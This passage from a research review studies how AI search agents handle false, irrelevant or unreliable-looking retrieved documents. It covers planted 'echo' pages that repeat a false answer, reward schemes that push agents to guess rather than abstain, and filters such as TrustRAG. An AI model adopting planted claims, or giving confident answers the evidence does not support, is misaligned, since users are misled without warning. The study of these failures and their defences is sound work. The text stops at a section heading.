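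Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning over misleading results can make answers worse. The scores are too close to show this, since o4-mini's drop from 6.3% to 4.5% is a difference of two questions, but extra effort does not seem to bring a large or reliable gain. The questions are also hard for reasons unrelated to misinformation. On the wider set of 254 questions, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% correctly even when given only the documents that contain the answer.

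Training a model to reason at all may matter more than the effort setting. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen3 with and without a reasoning mode. The agents answered short factual questions using web search results that software had rewritten to contain a wrong answer. For instance, an agent asked to name the German chancellor might read that it is Olaf Scholz, who has left office. The largest Qwen3 model adopted such plausible false answers 57.7% of the time with reasoning and 75.7% without it. For a smaller version, the rates were 63.1% and 81.9%.

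The same study, from September 2026, has the most recent results for leading commercial models. Its 14 main models adopted plausible false answers at an average rate of 68.0%. The lowest rate was 41.1%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false answer about half the time.

This is a harsher test than *DRNoise* in one respect, because the software alters the results of every search and the agent may have no true page to find. Accepting the results can be reasonable on a question about recent events, but it is harder to defend on a question the model has already answered correctly without searching. On such questions, the four commercial models still adopted the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. Their developers have since released newer models, but no one appears to have published comparable results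 for them.

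## When every result is false or the source looks unreliable

When everything an agent finds is false or off topic, more searching can't help, so the agent can only rely on its parametric knowledge or decline to answer. In July 2026, Rousseau and colleagues used their document simulator to create these conditions for 12 systems, including Search-R1.

### How the simulator works

For each search, the simulator randomly sets whether the document will look trustworthy, be relevant and be true, and the open model Gemma 4 writes it to match. A document meant to look trustworthy gets a plausible web address and title. For one meant to look untrustworthy, the simulator takes an address from a public list of unreliable websites and prompts Gemma to write sensational clickbait. To make a document irrelevant, the simulator replaces the agent's query with a topic from an unrelated question. To make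 one false, it prompts Gemma to introduce severe errors.

The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set that requires persistent searching, with up to 100 searches per question. Rousseau and colleagues lowered one property at a time to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%. Including the fully reliable setting, there were seven scenarios, for a total of 12 × 2 × 200 × 7 = 33,600 runs.

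Three annotators checked a sample of 50 documents. Their judgements matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factual accuracy. Most mismatches involved documents meant to be true, which the annotators called false in 13 of 69 judgements. Some of the agents' mistakes in the fully reliable setting may therefore come from errors in the documents.

### A score that gives credit for declining

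Accuracy treats an abstention and a confident error alike. Rousseau and colleagues therefore also report a reliability-aware score, which awards points to each run as follows:

- correct answer: 1
- abstention, or running out of searches: 1 − reliability
- wrong answer, or no properly marked answer: 0

Only one property varies at a time, so reliability equals the level of that property. For example, if half the documents are false, reliability is 0.5. Abstaining then earns 0.5, a correct answer earns 1, and a confident wrong answer earns 0.

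In that scenario, GPT-5-mini with low reasoning effort answered 55.0% of questions correctly, abstained on 26.2% and got the rest wrong. Its reliability-aware score is 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.262, or about 0.68. Search-R1 answered 51.0% correctly and got the rest wrong, so it scores 0.51. The two differ by 4 points in accuracy but by 17 points in reliability-aware score.

Under this scoring, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than 1 − reliability. When every document is bad, abstaining scores as much as a correct answer, so answering never scores higher. Search-R1's training reward, however, gives nothing for abstaining, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

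The score has weaknesses. An agent that never answered would score 0 with good documents but a perfect 1 with wholly bad ones. Running out of searches also scores the same as abstaining, although the user waits through 100 searches and learns nothing. GPT-5-mini with high effort has the best published score for wholly bad documents, 0.96, but it also ran out of searches on 32% of questions when every document was good.

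Some published scores also don't match the published outcomes. GPT-5-nano with low effort gave wrong answers in about 35% of runs, averaged over the three wholly bad scenarios, so it should score at most 0.65, but the paper lists 0.83. The scores for Search-R1 and AutoRefine do match. The outcomes are therefore a safer basis than the scores for comparing the systems.

### Outcomes by property

Three agents in the table did not appear in the earlier experiments. SpiqaDR is a 3-billion-parameter agent that Rousseau and colleagues trained to search scientific papers. ASearcher, with 7 billion parameters, learned to carry out long searches. DR-Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that Shao, Asai and colleagues trained to write long answers with citations (*DR Tulu*, 2025).

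Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a correct answer, followed by the share that ended in a wrong one. The agent gave no usable answer in the remaining runs. The figures combine both question sets.

| System | All documents good | All look unreliable | All irrelevant | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 80.2% / 19.5% | 79.0% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 79.2% | 10.5% / 89.5% |
| AutoRefine | 67.4% / 14.4% | 70.2% / 16.0% | 7.1% / 31.1% | 6.5% / 65.0% |
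| SpiqaDR | 61.0% / 30.5% | 63.7% / 29.8% | 4.5% / 52.2% | 4.8% / 79.8% |
| ASearcher | 16.5% / 41.5% | 17.8% / 44.0% | 7.0% / 42.8% | 11.5% / 45.8% |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8% / 28.4% | 40.9% / 20.5% | 11.6% / 33.8% | 11.1% / 59.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 72.8% / 19.5% | 59.2% / 23.0% | 27.3% / 37.2% | 23.0% / 45.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% / 15.0% | 62.0% / 15.5% | 31.2% / 24.8% | 29.0% / 26.0% |
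| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% / 3.8% | 33.0% / 4.0% | 24.0% / 5.2% | 24.2% / 8.2% |

ASearcher's results are a poor guide to how it responds to bad evidence, because it probably did not work well in this set-up. It answered only 16.5% of questions correctly with good documents and failed to mark an answer properly in 42.0% of runs.

### Sources that look unreliable

Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly however unreliable the sources looked, and the results for AutoRefine and SpiqaDR also hardly changed. This stability did no harm in this test because the clickbait pages were true, and an agent that discounted them lost correct answers. GPT-5-mini with high effort lost almost half of its correct answers, as the share of runs in which it used up all 100 searches rose from 32.0% to 62.7%. With low effort, it abstained on 22.5% of questions, up from 14.0%.

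DR-Tulu's accuracy fell 19 points, mainly because more of its runs ended without a properly marked answer (34.6%, up from 10.8%). This looks more like a formatting failure than caution.

The GPT-5 systems and DR-Tulu also changed their queries when sources looked unreliable, more often naming a particular website or type of source. This strategy is sensible on the real web, but it can't succeed when the simulator is set to produce only untrustworthy pages, because a search for an official source returns more clickbait.

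The experiment varied only one property at a time, so no scenario combined an unreliable-looking source with a false claim. It can't show whether Search-R1 would be misled less often by a false claim on a clickbait site than by one in an encyclopedia. That is doubtful, because Search-R1 didn't respond to the same cues on true pages, though GPT-5.4 did defer less to a tentatively worded forum post in *DRNoise*.

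Search-R1 may ignore these cues partly because it sees only one document. When two sources conflicted, 11 of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred a government or newspaper over a named individual or social media user. The 13 included four sizes of Qwen2.5, the model family that Search-R1 belongs to.

Models can also judge a website's authority when that is their only task. But Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) found in *AuthorityBench* that showing models the page's text consistently made their judgements worse. So a model that can judge authority may still judge it badly while reading a page for an answer.

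A source's appearance can also mislead stronger models. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a source described a plausible method but reported a confidence interval far too narrow for its sample. Each model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed that claim alone, but the models often still gave the flawed source weight when combining all four sources into an estimate. Across three subject areas, adding impossible statistics to a described method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

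### Irrelevant and false documents

When Search-R1 received only irrelevant documents, its confident errors rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The documents contained no planted answer, so it must have guessed, misremembered or misread something unrelated. It sometimes does this with ordinary search results too. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check whether agents' reasoning depended on the text they retrieved. They report that it did not in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1 and 11.1% for AutoRefine.

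Other systems more often gave no answer. AutoRefine ended without a properly marked answer in 61.9% of runs, up from 18.2%, and SpiqaDR's abstention rate rose from 8.5% to 38.0%. GPT-5-mini abstained on 44.0% of questions with low effort. With high effort, it rarely abstained but ran out of searches on 70.0% of questions.

False documents caused confident errors more often than irrelevant ones did in every system in the table. SpiqaDR abstained on only 15.2% of questions when the documents were false, less than half its rate when they were irrelevant. Search-R1 never abstained and got 89.5% wrong. Unlike an irrelevant document, which clearly doesn't answer the question, a false one often contains something that looks like an answer.

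The scenario in which half the documents are false tests whether an agent can combine evidence. A claim that appears twice is probably true, because the true documents draw on the same facts while the false ones may disagree. An agent that searched five times for the same fact would have an 81% chance of seeing at least two true documents.

If an agent's answer depended on a single document, its accuracy here would be halfway between its accuracy with only true documents and with only false ones. AutoRefine and SpiqaDR were within a point of halfway, and Search-R1 was about 6 points above it. GPT-5-mini with medium effort was 12 points above halfway and GPT-5-nano with high effort was 16, which suggests that they compared documents more effectively. Comparing documents this way would lower accuracy against echoes, where the repeated claim is the false one.

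### What one document per search leaves out

An agent that receives only one document per search can't immediately notice that its results disagree. This setup also differs from the training of Search-R1 and AutoRefine, which learned with three documents per search, though it matches that of SpiqaDR, which learned with one.

The simulator also never returns an empty page. Gemma is instructed not to refuse a query or ask for clarification, so a search for something that doesn't exist still produces a confidently worded paragraph, whereas on the real web, finding nothing is a useful clue. Both features probably make the test harder than a real search. But the false documents contain severe errors, which should be easier to notice than one changed date in an otherwise accurate article.

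### Correct answers from memory

Even when every document was false, the agents answered 33.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly on average. On BrowseComp-Plus, they managed 0.3%. The likeliest explanation is that the models already knew many HotpotQA answers, and the no-search baseline supports this:

| System | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, only false documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 65.5% | 60% |
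| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 61.0% | about 58% |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 53.5% | about 46% |
| Search-R1 | 32.0% | about 21% |
| AutoRefine | 25.0% | about 13% |
| SpiqaDR | 21.0% | about 10% |
| DR-Tulu | 18.5% | about 22% |

The approximate figures are double the combined rates for both question sets, since almost none of the correct answers came from BrowseComp-Plus.

GPT-5-mini kept nearly all its accuracy, while Search-R1 lost about a third and AutoRefine about half, so the smaller agents seem to have abandoned many correct answers they could have given from memory. DR-Tulu's small gain amounts to about seven questions and may be due to chance.

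A correct answer in the last column can have different causes. If the agent also answers correctly without searching, it probably recalled the answer and kept it despite the false pages. That is a kind of resistance, but it doesn't show that the agent can judge documents when it can't recall the answer. If the agent can't answer correctly without searching, it may have guessed correctly by luck, or a supposedly false page may have contained the answer.

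The published baseline gives only totals, which aren't enough to separate these cases question by question. But guessing seems to account for some of the correct answers. Some HotpotQA questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two people was born first, so a guess is right about half the time. These comparison questions made up 44 of the 200 questions but half of those Search-R1 answered correctly without search.

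BrowseComp-Plus therefore shows more clearly how false documents affect agents when they can't answer from memory. With only false documents, 41.3% of runs on that set ended in a wrong answer and 33.5% in an abstention. Most of the others ran out of searches or ended without a marked answer.

But larger models may be able to recall some of the set's answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six large open models on it without search, and within four attempts per question the models found the right answer at least once on 20% to 45% of questions. The models then searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the answer, and their average success rate fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. So a model that can recall an answer may still abandon it when its searches find no support, even if nobody has planted a false claim.

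Models also differ in how many of the same questions they can answer from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model correctly answered 36.7% of 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without retrieval, while Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. One model's no-search baseline therefore can't be used for another.

### Do narrow rewards make agents brittle?

Rousseau and colleagues conclude that narrow reinforcement-learning rewards tend to produce brittle agents, and that the scale and diversity of GPT training produce more robust ones. A plausible reason is that a reward for correct final answers doesn't assess whether sources are independent or how an agent resolves conflicts between them, as *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out.

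But the comparison with GPT-5 can't establish the claim. The open agents have 3 to 8 billion parameters and start from different versions of Qwen. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its GPT-5 models or all of their training, which may also have included outcome rewards. The prompts also differ. Search-R1's prompt tells it to answer directly once it needs no more knowledge, while GPT-5's only describes a research system that searches to respond to the user, and neither prompt mentions abstaining.

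Differences among the open agents don't closely match how narrow their rewards are. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRefine's reward as measuring word overlap with the reference answer. It also gives 0.1 for a wrong answer if the agent's notes contain the right one. SpiqaDR's reward multiplies scores for finding the right papers, matching a reference answer and following the required format.

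DR-Tulu has the broadest reward, in which a judge model scores long answers against a changing list of criteria. When every document was false, it still gave a wrong answer in 59.1% of runs and failed to mark an answer in another 27.3%. But Shao and colleagues used only long-form questions in its reinforcement learning, which may have put it at a disadvantage when giving short answers.

A better comparison is with the Qwen2.5 models without search training that Rousseau and colleagues ran in the same simulator. In this table, the figures for bad documents are averages over the three scenarios in which one property is at 0%.

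| Model | Correct, good documents | Correct, bad documents | Reliability-aware score, bad documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60% | 22% | 0.46 |
| SpiqaDR, trained from that model | 61% | 24% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 80% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68% | 36% | 0.67 |

Search-R1 answered more questions correctly than the untrained 7B model, with both good and bad documents. It scored lower with bad documents because it almost never declined to answer. This supports a narrower version of the claim, that exact-match training makes an agent more accurate but less likely to abstain. The comparison isn't exact, since Search-R1 apparently started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. SpiqaDR, which did start from the model it is compared with, barely changed on any measure.

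Size may also explain part of GPT-5's advantage. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had no search training, scored 0.67 with bad documents, compared with 0.45 for the 7B version.

The software around a model can matter as much as either. Rousseau and colleagues also ran DR-Tulu with a wrapper that closed the model's reasoning section as soon as it opened. With only irrelevant documents, the wrapper raised confident errors from 33.8% to 73.9%, mostly because the model marked an answer in runs where it had previously failed to. The share of correct answers stayed at about 12%. Both versions used the same weights, so the reward can't explain the 40-point difference.

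## Whether agents flag false evidence or decline to answer

Suppose an agent reads on one page that Hearst entered publishing in 1887 and on another, wrongly, that he did so in 1890. The agent may notice the conflict in its reasoning. In its answer, it may flag the conflict by telling the user that the sources disagree, abstain by declining to give a date, or silently adopt 1890, which leaves the user with a wrong date and no reason to check it. Noticing can come before any of these responses, and it helps the user only if it changes the final answer.

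Accuracy scores hide most of this. They give full marks to an agent that answers 1887 without mentioning the other page.

### What agents tell the user

To measure flagging, Korn had a second model sort each response into one of seven categories. Correct answers can be confident, uncertain, or accompanied by an explicit warning about the conflicting evidence, and wrong answers can be confident or uncertain. The other two categories are hedging, in which the response gives both candidate answers without choosing, and giving no real answer. Korn considers a correct answer with a warning the safest result, and ranks hedging above no answer because it still shows the user the correct answer.

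The table gives the results for all 921 questions with the adversarial passage in the corpus. It merges uncertain answers with confident ones. The second column of figures is 100% minus the sum of the others.

| System | Correct, conflict flagged | Correct, not flagged | Hedged | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent debate | 21.6% | 5.3% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| Search agent | 14.9% | 36.6% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
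| Recursive reader | 12.7% | 56.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |
| Single-retrieval pipeline | 7.5% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.5% |

The flagging rates are upper bounds because the judge missed almost no warnings, but only about half of those it reported were real. Korn's corrected estimates are 10–11% for the debate system, 7–8% for the agent, 6% for the recursive reader and 3–4% for the pipeline. This correction assumes the judge errs equally often on every system, which may not be true. For instance, the agent tends to narrate its search, and a judge could mistake some of that narration for a warning.

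The debate system's lead is also less impressive than it looks. The judge reported flagging in 17% of the system's responses on the clean corpus, which had no planted contradiction, so the adversarial passage raised the rate by less than five percentage points.

The agent flagged conflicts about twice as often as the pipeline, but this category includes only correct answers, and the agent was correct about three times as often. According to the judge, 29% of the agent's correct answers flagged a conflict, compared with 45% of the pipeline's. Searching again made GPT-5-mini much more likely to answer correctly, but there is no sign that it made the model more likely to report the conflicts it found.

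The flagging category excludes wrong answers, so it also leaves out some warnings, though some of those would not have helped the user. Most of the agent's wrong answers repeated some of the adversarial passage's language about other sources being out of date. Such an answer may well show the user that sources disagree, but it casts doubt on the accurate sources.

Hedging is a weaker way to inform the user, and the agent did it more often than the pipeline. The value of a hedge depends on its wording. For example, the debate system answered the Wipro question by listing both men as correct, which doesn't tell the user that one of them is wrong. The debate system also hedged on 29.6% of questions with a clean corpus, so its hedges are poor evidence of a false document.

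All of these systems could answer in full sentences, but Search-R1's exact-match reward discourages that. An agent trained with this reward scores 0 if it includes a warning in its answer, even when the answer is right. For example, if the correct answer is "1887", then "1887, though several pages give 1890" scores 0 because the two don't match exactly.

### What agents write in their reasoning

The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before the answer, so an agent could remark on a bad document there without a penalty. Rousseau and colleagues looked for such remarks in the runs from their document simulator. They sampled 100 reasoning steps for each combination of system, scenario and question set, 15,400 in total, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each step contained a concern that a source was untrustworthy, irrelevant or factually wrong.

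Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never flagged false evidence or declined to answer, under any condition. This is more surprising for AutoRefine, because it was trained to write a separate note after each search that summarises and filters the evidence.

SpiqaDR and ASearcher mostly commented on the irrelevance of documents and rarely on their trustworthiness or factual errors. When every document was irrelevant, SpiqaDR flagged this in nearly 80% of its sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and in nearly all of them on HotpotQA. It still gave a confident wrong answer to about half of the questions in that scenario.

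GPT-5-nano commented on document quality more often at higher reasoning effort, but the pattern for GPT-5-mini was less clear. OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, and a summary may omit a comment the model made. Comparisons with the open agents, whose full reasoning is visible, are therefore unreliable.

Some of the sampled steps did not follow a bad document. The rates measure how often an agent raises concerns somewhere in its reasoning, not how often it catches a given false page. This distinction matters little for Search-R1, whose rate was close to zero even when every document was false.

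Degrading the documents changed how often agents remarked on them more on HotpotQA than on BrowseComp-Plus. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that agents can recall more of the HotpotQA facts and check the documents against them. If so, agents are least likely to notice a falsehood on questions where they recall few of the facts, which is where users most need them to notice.

For some models, written remarks about a conflict may also have little influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in single-retrieval pipelines by asking models to write out the answer their context implied, the answer they would give on their own, any conflict between the two, and how they resolved it. They then inserted mistakes into this record or cut it short. These edits strongly changed the final answers only for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The Claude models' answers depended much less on the record, although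 writing it had raised their accuracy slightly.

### Why exact match removes abstention

Abstaining is easier to measure than flagging, and the effect of training on it is much clearer. Under exact match, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, then

expected reward for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

expected reward for abstaining = 0

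A guess therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting that the evidence is missing whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is only 1%.

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and both abstentions and errors earn 0, GRPO steadily discourages abstaining. Suppose that, of six runs on one question, one is right, two abstain and three are wrong. The average reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the correct run has an advantage of +2.24 and each of the other five has −0.45. Training discourages each abstention exactly as much as each error, and an abstention can never have a higher advantage than another run in its group. Training also strongly encourages the correct run, which, like the wrong ones, committed to an answer.

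Yang and colleagues measured the effect by hiding the evidence for a question. They searched the corpus with the question, with the article's title plus the answer, and with the primary passage, then masked any related passages that gave the answer. They repeated this until a search found no more such passages, for up to four rounds, and discarded questions if they couldn't confirm that the answer was gone. The agent should decline to answer the remaining questions.

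Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Yang and colleagues trained it with the Search-R1 recipe and a prompt that allowed abstaining. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

One question asked for the childhood nickname that the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. When the evidence was hidden, the model trained on exact match invented a plausible nickname. The released Search-R1 searched for variants of the same phrase three times, then gave a vague answer that neither named a nickname nor clearly declined. Yang and colleagues counted this answer as wrong.

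Search-R1 still abstained on 36.6% of the deleted-evidence questions when its prompt allowed it, while the model that Yang and colleagues trained themselves abstained on only 1.4% in the same evaluation. A likely reason is that Search-R1's training prompt never mentions abstaining. Reinforcement learning can only discourage what a model does during training, and Search-R1 probably seldom abstained then. A developer who changes the training prompt to allow abstaining, but keeps the exact-match reward, may therefore end up with a model that abstains less.

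The problem also occurs outside search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which tested models on artificially created maths problems with no answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning sharply reduced the models' refusals and made them invent more answers. This supports the explanation that the reward causes the problem, because these models had no documents to mislead them.

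### Abstention as a sign of detection

An abstention is only a weak sign that the agent found something wrong with its evidence. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained just 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. For Search-R1 with the permissive prompt, the rates were 36.6% and 30.2%. At those rates, if half of a set of questions had their evidence deleted, a question on which Search-R1 abstained would have about a 55% chance of being one of them, up from 50%.

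The abstentions may still have been reasonable. The questions are hard, and Search-R1 answers only about a quarter of them correctly on the clean corpus. It often fails to find evidence that exists, and abstaining is then sensible. The small gap shows only that abstention is a weak sign of whether the corpus is clean.

Abstention rates can differ more when the evidence changes more. In the simulator, GPT-5-mini with low effort abstained on 14.0% of questions when every document was good, 45.0% when every document was false, and 44.0% when every document was irrelevant. Its abstentions therefore don't indicate whether the evidence was false or just irrelevant.

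Agents probably also find it harder to decline to answer when a document is false than when it is missing, because a false document seems to supply an answer. SpiqaDR's abstention rate was lower with false documents than with irrelevant ones, which is consistent with this.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The simplest correction is to make a wrong answer cost something. If it earns −λ while an abstention still earns 0, then

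expected reward for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*)λ

which is above zero only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 9%. That threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. A developer can choose the threshold based on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

Yang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, so their reward still favours answering even when the answer is unlikely to be correct. They also gave only 0.25 for a correct answer when the agent had not retrieved the primary evidence. Such an agent needs a higher chance of being correct, about 29% (0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1)), before answering is better than abstaining, which gives it more reason to abstain or keep searching.

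The rule works only if the agent can judge its own chance of being right, and false documents undermine that judgment. Eight pages that all give 1890 can make a wrong answer look almost certain, and an agent that is certain has no reason to abstain, whatever the penalty. Results from Yang and colleagues fit this. They trained one model with the penalty and a mixture of altered corpora, including some with the evidence deleted, where abstaining earned a reward of 1. The model abstained on 32.5% of the deleted-evidence test questions, compared with 1.4% after exact-match training. But when eight pages repeated a false answer, it adopted that answer on 69.4% of the questions it could answer, slightly more than the 67.7% after exact-match training.

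The penalty wasn't the main source of the abstentions, either. Without one, the models abstained on 31.3% of deleted-evidence questions, presumably because training included cases where abstaining was the right answer. In other runs, penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 raised this to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on the clean corpus fell from 24.7% without a penalty to 20.9% as the penalty rose.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

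Even a well-chosen penalty can disappear inside the training algorithm, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take six runs on a question the agent fails to answer, of which two abstain and four are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, −λ, −λ, −λ and −λ, so

average = −4λ / 6 ≈ −0.667λ

standard deviation = λ√(2 × 4) / 6 ≈ 0.471λ

advantage of an abstention = 0.667λ / 0.471λ ≈ +1.41

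advantage of a wrong answer = −0.333λ / 0.471λ ≈ −0.71

The penalty cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the model receives the same push towards abstaining whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 1.

| Penalty | Abstention, divided | Wrong answer, divided | Abstention, not divided | Wrong answer, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +0.067 | −0.033 |
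| 1 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +0.667 | −0.333 |

The cancellation is exact only in groups with no correct run. In a group of six with one correct run, two abstentions and three wrong answers, a penalty of 0.1 gives the correct run an advantage of +2.22, each abstention −0.29 and each wrong answer −0.54. A penalty of 1 raises the advantage of each abstention to +0.45. The size of the penalty therefore matters in groups like this one, as the threshold implies.

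An agent that fails most of its questions will produce many groups with no correct run, and dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation gives those groups far too much influence. With a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers and no division, an abstention in the failed group has an advantage of 0.067, and the correct run in the mixed group has 0.883, about 13 times as much. With division, the figures are 1.41 and 2.22, so abstention is rewarded about 64% as strongly as a correct answer, although the penalty should only discourage wild guesses.

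Yang and colleagues found that with standard GRPO and a penalty of 0.1, the abstention rate on questions with available evidence rose to 61–79% within 50 training steps. They therefore subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation.

### Rewarding abstention

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach in AWA-RL, from July 2026. A wrong answer still earns 0, but an abstention earns something, and how much depends on the question. They first run an agent that has not learned to abstain on each training question and record how often it is right, *s*, treating anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is then

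1 − *s*^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly training favours attempting an answer. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 on a question the first agent almost never answers correctly, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time, and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. Judged by the first agent's success rate alone, answering is the better choice above roughly 25%. At γ = 1, it would be the better choice only above 50%.

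A second term adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how often the agent abstains across each batch of training questions. The reward falls, and can become negative, if the agent abstains more than its success rates justify, and rises if it abstains too little.

This adjustment matters because even a small fixed reward for abstaining can teach a model to abstain on nearly every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. The result was the same at 0.10, and at 0.20 the model abstained on 92.1%.

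The cancellation in GRPO may explain why such a small reward was enough. In a group with no correct answers, where abstentions earn 0.05 and wrong answers earn 0, the abstentions have the same advantage as if they earned 0.5. A model that has not yet learned to search fails often, and abstaining is much easier to learn than a multi-step search. When Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to search by having it imitate a stronger model, a fixed reward of 0.20 no longer caused a collapse, and the trained model abstained on 23.9% of questions.

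Adding unanswerable questions to training also had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training questions, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, but the model that had first learned by imitation abstained on only 1.8%.

AWA-RL gave better results. The main test ran the model that had first learned by imitation on 1,000 multi-step questions from each of three datasets. Precision here is the share of attempted answers that are correct.

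| Training | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 0.552 | 1.2% | 0.559 |
| Fixed reward of 0.20 | 0.488 | 23.9% | 0.649 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.529 | 19.2% | 0.662 |

For every 1,000 questions, AWA-RL produced about 180 more abstentions than training without a reward for abstaining. Around 157 of these replaced wrong answers and 23 replaced correct ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for most purposes. These figures are for γ = 0.2, the best of six settings on the same test questions, so the true benefit may be slightly smaller.

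None of these tests included false documents. In Yang and colleagues' deletion test, the released AWA-RL model abstained on 0% of questions, although it ran with its own prompt, which explicitly allows it to answer that there is "not enough information". On one of their two question sets, 59.6% of runs ended with the agent asking for a fifth search after using its four, 26.8% ended in a wrong guess, and 13.6% ran over the length limit.

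The four-search limit puts AWA-RL at a disadvantage, because its training allowed up to 20 rounds of searching. An agent that reaches the limit while still searching hasn't wrongly decided to answer, and it might have abstained if given more searches. But when Yang and colleagues doubled the limit to eight, AWA-RL still abstained on less than 1% of the questions. Its tendency to abstain seems to depend heavily on conditions close to those of its training. That tendency also gave AWA-RL no special protection against false evidence, since its deference under eight echoes was 58.6% in the earlier comparison.

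### Rewards for flagging

Neither AWA-RL's reward nor Yang and colleagues' gives an agent credit for flagging false evidence. Under both, an agent that answers 1887 gets the same reward whether or not it warns the user about the pages that give 1890. AWA-RL's answer format has room for a warning, since it includes a short rationale and a list of citations. But a separate part of its reward favours citing documents that support the answer and penalises irrelevant citations, so an agent might lose reward for citing a false page to refute it.

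Rousseau and colleagues propose their reliability-aware score as a starting point for training. It would reward abstaining when documents are bad, but it too gives a correct answer the same score with or without a warning.

Korn's category of correct answers with a warning is closer to what such a reward would need, but the judge isn't accurate enough to train on. About half of the responses it would reward contain no warning, and an agent could learn to produce whatever misleads the judge. Training would also need questions on which the sources agree, with a penalty for false warnings. Otherwise an agent could earn the reward by adding a warning to every answer, much as the models with a fixed reward for abstaining learned to decline every question.

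## Prompts, filters and training methods that reduce the effect

Penalizing wrong answers made the models that Yang and colleagues trained abstain more often, but they still adopted a claim that eight pages repeated. Preventing this requires changing what the agent reads or how it searches. The easiest changes don't involve retraining the model, but most of them don't work.

### Defences that leave the model unchanged

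Yang and colleagues tried five defences on a Qwen2.5-7B model that had not been trained to search. One adds a warning to the prompt, and another removes near-duplicates from the search results. A provenance check merges pages that seem to follow the same writing template. TrustRAG groups similar passages and discards groups that look planted. MADAM-RAG runs a debate between copies of the model about the retrieved passages.

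| Defence | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes | Accuracy, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Warning prompt | 42.1% | 58.3% | 61.0% | 4.7% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 41.3% | 55.9% | 63.0% | 4.8% |
| Provenance check | 44.9% | 56.1% | 59.4% | 5.8% |
| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 41.7% | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| MADAM-RAG | 7.4% | 40.6% | 48.4% | 2.8% |

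The warning, the duplicate removal and the provenance check made no clear difference. Most of these rates are based on roughly 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The result for the warning is consistent with *DRNoise*, where a general instruction to verify helped far less than one that nearly identified the false document.

The provenance check had little to detect, because the echoes share no template. It did reduce the effect in *Evidence Laundering*, the study that introduced it, so it may still catch a campaign that reuses one template. The duplicate removal probably failed too, because the echoes were paraphrased.

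TrustRAG more than halved deference under eight echoes but did much less against one, presumably because a single false page has no similar pages to cluster with. MADAM-RAG, the debate system that abstained on 76% of clean questions, showed the opposite pattern, and under eight echoes it still deferred on almost half of the few questions it could answer.

### Why a filter can't supply missing evidence

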